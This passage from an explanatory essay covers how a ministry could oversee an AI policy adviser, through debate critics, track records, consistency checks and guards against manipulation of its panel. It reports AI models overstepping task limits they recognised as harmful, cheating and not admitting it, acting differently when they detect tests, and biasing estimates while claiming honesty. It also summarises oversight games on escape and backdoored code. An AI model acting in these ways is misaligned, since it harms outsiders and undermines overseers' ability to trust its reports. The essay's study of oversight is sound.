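Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set that harder test in *Confirmation bias*. They gave people difficult questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told them that the AI model's answers were correct most of the time but not always. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

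In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a chatbot. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 69 per cent, but the arguments did not produce a significantly larger improvement. Neither group beat the 75 per cent that people would have scored by accepting the chatbot's answer every time.

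In the second study, which allowed far more time, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, meant to help them find mistakes. That half scored 73 per cent and the rest 74. Specialists judged that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study.

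The freelancers' confidence is more worrying than their scores, because after their research they became surer of the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A freelancer who confirmed three of the model's claims may have taken this as support for its conclusion, even though the mistake was in a fourth. Some mistakes may also have been too hard for a non-expert to find in 20 minutes. The pattern persisted in a later round that offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

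The ministry's reviewers could easily do the same. They would confirm that the adviser had quoted the hospital data correctly and got the doses right, and each successful check would make 7,000 deaths seem more believable. Recchia and colleagues warn that the model's answer can bias reviewers who haven't read it, if they can guess what it would be. The ministry should still hide the prediction until members have made their first estimates, but this will help less if everyone knows that the adviser favours strict rules.

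The first study had a more encouraging result on the questions that the model got wrong, where people who had read arguments for both answers did better than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. But a ministry might care more about those cases than about the average. Suppose an adviser makes 100 proposals, and 75 of them are sound. If the ministry approves them all, it is right 75 times and adopts 25 bad policies. If reviewers with a critic's help reject 15 of the bad proposals but also 15 of the sound ones, they too are right 75 times, but the ministry adopts only 10 bad policies. That is an improvement if adopting a bad policy does more harm than losing a good one.

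### What makes a critic useful

The ministry could try to save its experts' time by having AI models judge the debates. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 47.5. Claude's fall could have been chance. Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they had fewer mistakes for a debate to correct than people did, and more right answers for it to overturn.

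In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a more specific explanation of when AI judges benefit from debate. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, for which they could check every answer. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it, a copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so its disagreement was some evidence of an error. In Carro and colleagues' debates, by contrast, one side always had to argue against the truth.

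Developers could use such verdicts as rewards when they train the stronger model. Approving a wrong solution would then reward the model for bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues compared this arrangement with open consultancy, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale with three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference with the other two. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not give the same benefit.

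Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the three successful pairs, the judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91 per cent of their correct verdicts after a debate. In one unsuccessful pair, that share was 82 per cent under consultancy but only 31 per cent with a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense, and a ministry can test for them.

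Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict at least 94 per cent of the time. This suggests the ministry could start with a single written critique and hold a full debate only on objections the adviser disputes. But debates about policy may need more rounds than debates about code, because a judge can't run a policy to see whether it works.

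### How far a weaker judge can reach

In all these experiments, the judge was at most moderately weaker than the systems it judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the difference grows. They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If an overseer has a rating of *E<sub>G</sub>* and the system it oversees has a rating of *E<sub>H</sub>*, the overseer's chance of winning is

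$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

When both sides have equal ratings, each has an even chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven, and one rated 800 points lower wins about one in a hundred.

Each model had a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each of four games. Engels and colleagues then worked out how the ratings in each game rose with general ability. A gap of 400 points in general ability doesn't mean that the overseer wins one game in eleven, because general ability may matter much more in one game than in another.

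| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI system from escaping its company's control | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than those of the other games, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. As the gap widens further, success in the other games keeps falling, while in debate it settles at about 50 per cent.

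These figures already assume that people use *nested oversight* wherever it helps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the most capable system. Smaller gaps in ability make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of four checks succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time.

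The 400-point figures are also extrapolated from fitted lines, since the weakest and strongest models that Engels and colleagues tested in early 2025 were only 274 points apart. The researchers had to instruct the models to deceive, and a system with its own reasons for deceiving might behave differently.

One result favours debate within the tested range. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether a judge can decide a question beyond her, which is what the ministry needs to know.

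A health ministry and its adviser have no Elo ratings to compare. Researchers can also identify each game's winner within minutes, whereas the effect of the antibiotic rules may still be in dispute after five years. The numbers are a reason to expect oversight to get harder as advisers improve, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that this review will succeed.

### Debating the antibiotic rules

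A debate about the antibiotic rules could begin like the one about the holiday. The ministry would ask a second AI system to attack the rules or propose something better, such as a milder version. This helps the reviewers, who could not list the adviser's rejected alternatives on their own. If a milder version would save nearly as many people, the second system can win the debate by describing it. It can also point out omissions the panel never thought to ask about, such as the effect on farms.

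The two systems can then divide the predicted benefit as Alice and Bob divided the primes. Suppose the adviser attributes 1,800 of the 3,000 avoided deaths to hospitals and 1,200 to everywhere else. The critic challenges the hospital figure. The adviser replies that it based the figure on an earlier pilot, in which doctors followed similar rules in 90 per cent of cases. The critic says the pilot's report gives 60 per cent. A panel member checks the report and finds that the critic is right.

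If the benefit in hospitals is proportional to how often doctors follow the rules, the estimate of deaths prevented there falls from 1,800 to 1,200, and expected deaths rise from 7,000 to 7,600. The member has made this correction without understanding the adviser's model.

In Irving and colleagues' game, the critic would now have won. But the proposed rules would still avert 2,400 deaths, well above the 1,000 that the ministry requires. The ministry should therefore ask panel members for new probabilities on the target questions after they have seen which claims survived, rather than ask them to name a winner.

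Many disputes about the rules do not end as neatly as the one about the pilot.

| Dispute | What it comes down to | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did doctors in the pilot follow the rules in 90 per cent of cases? | A figure in a report | Anyone who opens the report |
| Do the rules apply to farm animals? | A clause in the rules | A lawyer |
| Is there enough of the drug that doctors will switch to? | Stocks and orders | A pharmacist |
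| Will doctors still follow the rules in year five? | Two forecasts of behaviour | Nobody yet |
| How quickly will resistance fall once prescribing does? | Two models that fit past data equally well | Nobody yet |
| Are 400 extra hospital admissions an acceptable price? | Values | Ministers |

Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The fourth and fifth disputes have the same problem. Each side can keep listing weaknesses in the other's model, but the debate never reaches a fact the judge can check, so she may side with the better writer. Irving and colleagues' method for dividing up a long simulation doesn't help either, because it works only for simulations without chance, and the spread of resistance is partly random.

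A debate can also fail when the critic is right but can't find the mistake. Bob won because he knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Suppose the critic has good reason to think the rules will avert only 800 deaths, because every earlier reform had a small effect, but can't say which of the adviser's 200 assumptions are wrong. The adviser can then defend each assumption that comes up and appear to win, even though small errors across many of the 200 add up to 2,200 deaths. Elasky and colleagues mention a newer form of debate that aims to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate, but their experiments did not test it. Until someone shows that it works on questions like this one, the panel should continue to consider the record of past reforms, however well the adviser answers individual objections.

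The same limits apply to B, the expert who thinks she has found a mechanism that earlier reforms did not use. One AI system could argue her case to A and C one step at a time while another attacked it. If the disputed steps rested on trial results or laboratory measurements that A and C could check, A and C would have grounds to raise their estimates. If a step required them to trust a model of how thousands of doctors will behave, they would still have to put a probability on that step themselves.

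Before relying on a critic, the ministry can test it on old proposals with known mistakes, including some that specialists have planted. Panel members would review half of the proposals with the critic's help and half without. The organisers would record how many mistakes the critic found that the members had missed, how many of its objections were false, and how often members opened the source instead of relying on the critic. As with AI panel members, at least one critic should be unrelated to the adviser.

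When nobody can settle a dispute yet, the ministry can ask both systems to predict a result that will be known sooner. The adviser's model might predict that resistance to a common antibiotic will fall by four percentage points in the first year, while the critic's model predicts a fall of one point. The hospitals' figures will then give some evidence of which model to believe, four years before the disputed death count is available.

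## Judging the AI adviser by its record

If the adviser predicts a four-point fall in resistance and the hospitals then record one, the ministry learns something about the adviser's accuracy as well as the effect of the rules. The organisers can gather many more results like this by giving the adviser seed questions, as they did with the panel. They could then estimate how often an adviser with this record is right about such claims, without anyone having to follow its argument.

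People often rely on an adviser's record when they can't evaluate the advice itself, as patients do with doctors. A mayor who orders people off the coast before a storm can't check the equations in the weather model. She trusts the model because forecasters have compared its predictions with the weather every day for years and know how often it is wrong.

A record also reflects mistakes that no critic thought to look for. If the adviser tends to leave out effects on farms, its predictions for past reforms that affected farms should be less accurate. The organisers would see the lower score even if they never found the reason.

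Shulman described a more ambitious version on 80,000 Hours. Researchers would write a short list of rules for good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. They would test AI systems that follow the rules on questions with known answers. They would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it could no longer do so. The list has to be short because a long enough one could contain the answers. Shulman expects that systems following the strengthened rules would handle hard topics much better than people do now.

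He also suggests testing such systems on history, for example by giving one only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. Political opponents could each train a system by the same methods and compare the results. If the systems agreed, a voter who understood none of the details would have some reason to believe them, just as she might be impressed that scientists of every religion agree about when dinosaurs lived.

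But Shulman doesn't think accuracy is enough. When Wiblin suggested that a model's "amazing track record" would persuade everyone to trust its forecasts, Shulman called people's ability to trust that the AI is honest "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber makes a hopeful case for AI advisers but concedes that it may be too hard to confirm that their advice is wise and accurate.

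### What an endorsement is worth

The panel's performance-weighted estimate was a 35 per cent chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths. Suppose the organisers have tested the adviser on similar claims about past policies, and it endorsed 95 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. It now endorses the claim about the antibiotic rules. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true rises to

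$$\frac{0.35\times0.95}{0.35\times0.95+0.65\times0.10}\approx 84\%.$$

The minister, whose threshold is 50 per cent, would adopt the rules. But suppose the adviser endorses 60 per cent of false claims about untried policies. Replacing 0.10 with 0.60 gives only 46 per cent, and she would reject the rules.

Testing the adviser on more past policies would not settle which figure to use. If the organisers had tested it on 100 false claims and it had endorsed ten, its true rate of endorsing false claims of that kind would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent, which would put the final estimate between 74 and 91 per cent. A larger test would narrow that range, but the ministry would still not know whether the adviser endorsed false claims about untried policies at the same rate.

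If the ministry thinks rates of 10 and 60 per cent are equally likely, it should use their average, 35 per cent, which gives a 59 per cent chance that the claim is true. For that chance to reach 80 per cent, the ministry would have to be about 94 per cent sure that the rate is 10 per cent.

The panel's 35 per cent must also come from estimates that members gave before they saw the adviser's prediction. Otherwise the ministry would count the adviser's opinion twice.

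Because the adviser wrote the rules, it was always likely to endorse them, so its approval may mean less than its approval of someone else's plan. Ideally, the organisers would measure the two endorsement rates on the adviser's own earlier proposals, but there may be few with known results.

### How long a clean record has to be

An adviser could be right about nearly everything and still, once in 500 proposals, recommend something that kills thousands of people. A short record would probably not reveal this. If each proposal independently has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* proposals without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest value of *p* that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

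$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that the ministry adopts 40 AI proposals a year and can tell immediately whether each has failed.

| Proposals without a disaster | Disaster rate that is still possible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 | 6 months |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7.5 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 750 years |

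*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* expresses the hope that AI could help organisations reach 99.99 per cent reliability in avoiding corruption and lies. Establishing that reliability would take about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if there are no failures, and about 4,700 if there is one.

The ministry may have reasons besides the record to think a disaster is unlikely, such as a pharmacist's confirmation that none of the doses is dangerous. But it will probably replace the adviser with a newer version well before the record is long enough to show this by itself, and the new version may fail in different ways.

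Software could give the adviser 3,000 seed questions in a day, but related questions provide less evidence than independent ones, and a wrong answer about last quarter's infections is not a disaster. Shulman notes a similar limit on training AI forecasters. A system can make a million largely separate predictions about individual workers, but large events affect one another and "we have only one history". Training a system on the answer to one historical question can also reveal the answers to others. If researchers correct its forecast about quantum mechanics, they also give it a clue about nuclear weapons.

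### When the real question is harder

Questions with known answers are often easier than the ones a ministry needs answered. Researchers are more likely to have settled what a past reform did if its effects were large, quick and easy to measure.

The organisers can check whether the adviser gets worse as questions get harder. They could group past claims by how many panel members misjudged them, then compare how often the adviser was wrong in each group. Suppose it endorses 5 per cent of the false claims in the easiest group, 10 per cent in the middle group and 20 per cent in the hardest. If the rate doubled again for the antibiotic claim, to 40 per cent, the adviser's endorsement would raise the panel's estimate to 56 per cent instead of 84. But this is an extrapolation, like the one Engels and colleagues made for oversight games, and the real rate could level off or rise sharply.

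An adviser may also be less careful in long, difficult work than its answers to short questions suggest. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2026. In a simulation, they placed AI models partway through a hard technical task, at a point where the model was about to break the task's limits in a way that would harm outsiders. They let the model continue and, separately, asked it whether continuing would harm real people.

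Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave the right answer more often as the researchers added evidence of harm, but it still went ahead in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. Six of the seven models compared often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked directly, that doing so would cause harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person affected was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

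Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this explanation, and doing so would require detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

Seed questions are direct questions, whereas writing the antibiotic rules was a long task. The adviser might correctly answer that doctors rarely follow new rules 90 per cent of the time, yet still assume in its model that they will. Some tests should therefore resemble the real work. The organisers could ask the adviser to analyse a whole reform from another country and forecast its effects. They could then compare the forecast with unpublished results. They would probably find only a handful of suitable reforms, so these realistic tests would produce a very short record.

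### When the policy changes the world

The antibiotic rules are meant to change how doctors and patients behave, so the adviser may have earned its record under conditions that the rules would end. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't change the weather.

Suppose doctors currently test 40 per cent of patients who may have a resistant infection, and new rules require them to test everyone. If untested patients are as likely to be infected as tested ones, recorded infections will rise to two and a half times their present level even if no more people fall ill. An adviser could have predicted recorded infections perfectly for ten years by projecting past trends and still miss this rise. A better adviser would predict it, but the ministry could not tell from those ten years of predictions which kind of adviser it had.

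Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. He argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. If patients learn they must wait for a test, some may visit the doctor earlier and others may buy antibiotics abroad. Data from years when nobody had to wait can't show how many will do each.

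A doctor's record is better evidence than a weather model's in this respect, because it includes what happened after she treated people. But she built that record over many patients, and the ministry has only one country in which to try policies. This is another reason to prefer seed questions about past reforms, especially reforms that changed how hospitals tested patients or recorded deaths.

### When the adviser recognises a test

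AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

An adviser that recognises a test question about next month's infection count still has to forecast the count, so accurate answers to such questions are evidence of skill. But they may be weak evidence of how honestly the adviser will use that skill. It could give its best forecast whenever it recognised a seed question and distort its forecast when it believed a real policy was at stake.

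In AISI's simulations, newer Anthropic models broke the limits of their task less often but showed more awareness that they might be under test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain why one of them, Opus 5.5, behaved better. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own analysis and suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement. Another outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

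Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. But this may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice described a task that tempted models to cheat, and reported the effect of adding a sentence that told them the task was part of a benchmark. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent of attempts, while cheating by Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent.

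Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other traps that peralice set, but it cheated on a programming task from an ordinary benchmark. These experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of cheating in obvious tests would be poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

Anthropic's own figures point the same way. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal states that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The most useful information would be whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either.

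The ministry can measure part of the effect itself. It could put a few hundred questions to the adviser twice, in separate sessions, presenting each question once as a test and once as part of a real decision. If the adviser predicts larger benefits when a question is presented as part of a real decision, its test record is a poor guide to its advice. Matching answers are only mildly reassuring, because the adviser may have detected that both versions were tests. The organisers can make tests harder to detect by mixing seed questions into the adviser's daily work.

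Overseers also need to check that the adviser forecast the answers rather than looking them up. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Checking for contradictions

The ministry can also test the adviser's answers to the target questions directly, without waiting to learn whether they are true, by checking whether they are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that assigned both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election.

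They measure such contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose the forecaster will buy bets at the prices its probabilities imply, so it pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the Democrats win and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the Republicans win. A trader who sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so she makes at least 20 cents whoever wins.

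Paleka and Sudhir built software that writes related questions, asks AI forecasters to answer them, and scores how much the answers contradict each other. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the results were known. That makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy, at least for forecasters like the ones they tested.

A check on the antibiotic rules might go as follows. The adviser gives an 80 per cent chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths. In separate sessions, it puts the chance at 90 per cent if prescriptions fall by a fifth and 30 per cent if they don't, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they will. Those answers imply

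$$0.6\times90+0.4\times30=66\text{ per cent},$$

so at least one of its four figures must be wrong. The ministry doesn't know which, but it has a specific contradiction to ask about.

#### Changing who benefits

Answers should also stay the same when a detail unrelated to the facts changes. One of Shulman's rules for good reasoning is to imagine the same situation with the interested parties reversed. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Value Leakage* to look for bias in AI models. They asked for estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some sessions they told the model that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold, and in others that the user would donate if it was below.

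Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an estimate below 40 million to trigger the good donation. According to the summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in steps to 36 million. The summary also contains repeated assurances that it was being honest, which would have misled anyone who read only those.

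Company loyalty had a similar effect. Claude models gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against its maker, Google. Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small and that they did not test high-stakes tasks.

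The health ministry could use this test if the company behind its adviser also sells the rapid tests that the rules require. It could ask the adviser to estimate how many deaths the rules would avert with that company as the supplier, then ask again in a separate session with a rival as the supplier. If the two companies' rapid tests are equally good, the estimates should match apart from random variation. A match would not rule out biases about things the ministry didn't think to change, such as how much hospitals rely on AI.

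#### The consistent but wrong adviser

A consistent adviser can still be wrong. In the debate about the rules, the adviser assumed that doctors would follow them in 90 per cent of cases, while the pilot's report gave 60 per cent. The adviser could work out every forecast correctly from the wrong figure and so overestimate the number of lives saved. It would still pass every consistency check, because its probabilities would add up, its conditional forecasts would agree with its overall forecast, and its answers would not depend on who sold the tests.

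A dishonest adviser could pass the same way, by choosing one false starting point and calculating everything else from it. This probably gets easier as models improve, and a developer could train a model to be consistent without making it more accurate. The link that Paleka and Sudhir found between consistency and accuracy might then weaken. A contradiction should therefore lower trust in the adviser more than a lack of contradictions should raise it. Someone still has to read the pilot's report to catch the error about compliance.

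## How the procedure can be manipulated

Several parties besides a dishonest adviser might want to influence the result. The minister may have promised new rules before the election, and the company that sells the rapid tests would profit from those rules. A panel member may want a reputation as the best forecaster in the country. Each would interfere at a different step, so the ministry needs a separate defence against each.

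### Members who compete for a prize

Suppose the ministry offers $1,000 to whichever of 20 members gives the most accurate probability that prescriptions will fall by a fifth in year two. All 20 believe the chance is 70 per cent. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 5 per cent chance of winning a draw for the money. A member who says 100 per cent instead will win outright if prescriptions fall that far, so her chance of winning rises to 70 per cent. Her expected squared penalty is worse than an honest member's (0.30 against 0.21), but the prize depends only on who comes first.

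Her colleagues can work this out too. Once 14 members say 100 per cent and six say zero, each has a 5 per cent chance of winning and nobody can do better by switching, even though no member has reported what she believes. The average of their answers is still 70 per cent, but the median is 100.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulates a more realistic contest. One forecaster knows the true distribution behind each of five questions and competes with 30 others for three prizes. If she forecasts honestly, she wins a prize 13.5 per cent of the time, not much more than the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. If she alters the spread of two of her forecasts, she wins 17.3 per cent of the time. The gain from distorting one forecast is much smaller once a contest has about ten questions.

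Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which a better score gives a member a better chance of the prize. Suppose her chance of winning is 10 per cent multiplied by one minus the squared error of her forecast. If she believes an outcome is 70 per cent likely, she can expect a 7.9 per cent chance of winning by reporting 70 per cent, and a 7.0 per cent chance by reporting 100 per cent. But such a small difference may not persuade anyone to work hard. Sempere and Lawsen warn that making the chance of winning rise more sharply with the score would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

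Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. One of the ten best forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had commented less over time "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share". On the ministry's panel, the pharmacist who knows about the drug shortage and the doctor who knows how quickly untreated patients develop sepsis would both have a reason to keep quiet. Rewarding the whole panel for the accuracy of its forecast would encourage them to talk, but it would also let lazy members rely on their colleagues' work. The organisers should have everyone answer the seed questions before any discussion, so that helping a colleague doesn't reduce the weight given to a member's own forecasts.

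If members can choose which seed questions to answer, they may also avoid the hard ones. Someone whose squared penalty averages 0.16 can expect to worsen her average by answering any question whose true probability is between 20 and 80 per cent, even if she knows that probability exactly. Everyone should therefore answer every seed question.

Forecasters may also be tempted to misreport their probabilities on questions that take years to resolve. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who expected many points if the US government soon sued a large technology company. A "no" would probably take five years to arrive, and he wrote that he would no longer care about his score by then. A member of the ministry's panel could care just as little about their score for predicting deaths in year five.

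#### Honest on the seeds, dishonest on the target

A member who cares what the minister decides can answer the seed questions honestly to earn weight, then misstate her view on the target question. Her seed answers would give no sign of this. A, for example, has 53 per cent of the weight. If she put the chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths at 70 per cent, instead of the 40 per cent she believes, the panel's estimate would rise from 35 to 51 per cent and the minister would adopt the rules.

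The organisers should ask about financial interests before they appoint anyone. They should also recalculate the estimate without each member in turn. Leaving A out would lower it to 30 per cent, so the minister would know that her decision depended on one person. That would be a good reason to examine A's argument and ask who funds her laboratory, though it wouldn't prove A was lying.

### Friends on the other team

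Karger and colleagues admit that reciprocal scoring "is not knave-proof". A forecaster who has a friend on the other team can ask what its members will say, and both can collect their prizes without doing any research. Two friends could hardly move the median of a team of twelve, but if seven people on each team conspired, they could put both medians wherever they liked. The ministry would see two teams in close agreement and might take this as a sign of quality.

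Karger and colleagues recommend hiding who is on which team and monitoring how forecasters reason. They also suggest using more than two teams and scoring each forecaster against the combined forecast of all the other teams. With six teams, a friend on another team could reveal only one of the five forecasts that are combined. Their experiments did not test these measures against people trying to cheat.

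Anonymity doesn't stop the teams from coordinating if they already have the same number in mind. Once both have read the adviser's prediction of 7,000 deaths, each can easily guess that the other will give that number, so they don't need to contact each other. This is another reason to hide the prediction at first.

### Organisers who have seen the answers

The people who run the panel may have more power over the result than anyone on it. A, B and C gave probabilities of 40, 99 and 30 per cent, and the pooling rules described earlier combine these into results ranging from 13 to 75 per cent, depending on the rule. There are respectable arguments for each rule. An organiser who wants the minister to adopt the proposed rules could try every pooling rule, choose equal weights because the result favours adoption, and then write a sincere-sounding defence of that choice.

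Changing the seed questions is harder to spot. The truth fell outside B's ranges on ten of the 20. Suppose an organiser drops those ten on the grounds that they were unclearly worded, as forecasting questions sometimes are. B's calibration score rises from 0.00014 to 0.55. If everyone's information scores stay the same, B gets at least 40 per cent of the weight, however well A and C did on the remaining ten. The panel's estimate is then at least 60 per cent.

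The organiser can also bias the panel by inviting people who already favour strict prescribing, or by excluding a pessimist who missed a meeting. In the Classical Model, the organiser usually chooses the cut-off after seeing everyone's scores, and so can pick one that favours a particular result. All of this can happen without bad faith, because someone who expects the rules to work will naturally look harder for faults in the seeds that B got wrong.

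The main defence is advance registration. Before any member answers a question, the organisers give a dated plan to a body outside the ministry, such as the national audit office. The plan lists the members and seed questions, the source of each answer, the rule for combining forecasts, the cut-off and the permitted reasons for dropping a member or question.

Karger and colleagues preregistered their online experiment. They excluded 195 of the 1,479 people who completed it, for reasons they had listed beforehand, such as finishing in under 15 minutes or giving logically impossible forecasts. They had also named their main measure of accuracy in advance. Their two measures led to different conclusions about reciprocal scoring, so researchers free to choose the measure afterwards could have reported whichever result they preferred.

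Registration does not help if the seeds were already biased. The ministry could ask an outside group, perhaps resistance researchers in another country, to write 60 seeds and withhold the answers until members have replied. A public draw would then select 20. In a small field the outsiders may know the panel members or share their opinions, but they won't work for the minister. The register should also list every panel the ministry sets up, because otherwise the ministry could run three and publish only one.

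Finally, the organisers should publish the result under several weightings, including equal weights and weightings that leave out one member at a time. The main result must still come from the registered rule, because otherwise the minister could pick whichever number she liked.

### An adviser that persuades

The adviser could influence the estimate without the organisers' help by changing members' minds. In the largest study of AI models' ability to do this, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*).

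Models were most persuasive when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence, but many of their claims were wrong. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and models that make more claims also make more mistakes.

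These participants were members of the public taking an online survey, not specialists judging a question in their own field. Later work included experts, but they competed with the AI instead of being its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. After the researchers coached the debaters, the unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but AI limited to human message length and speed did no better than they did.

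Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up. However, among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Given these findings, a ministry could limit the adviser's case to 20 pages and give a critic the same space, though a correct explanation of a new mechanism may need more. It could also have members read the case rather than chat with the adviser, since conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message in the 2025 study. And it could collect another set of estimates a few weeks later, though people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

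AI's ability to persuade people has limits. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion about a universal basic income hardly changed people's opinions, whereas one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The situation of panel members reading a case for the rules is closer to the open conversation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions such as signing a petition. A shift in survey answers is therefore weak evidence of what a panel or minister would do.

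#### When the audience is expert

Studies of doctors provide better evidence about experts, although they tested wrong advice rather than deliberate persuasion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors offered recommendations without errors scored 84.9 per cent, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent.

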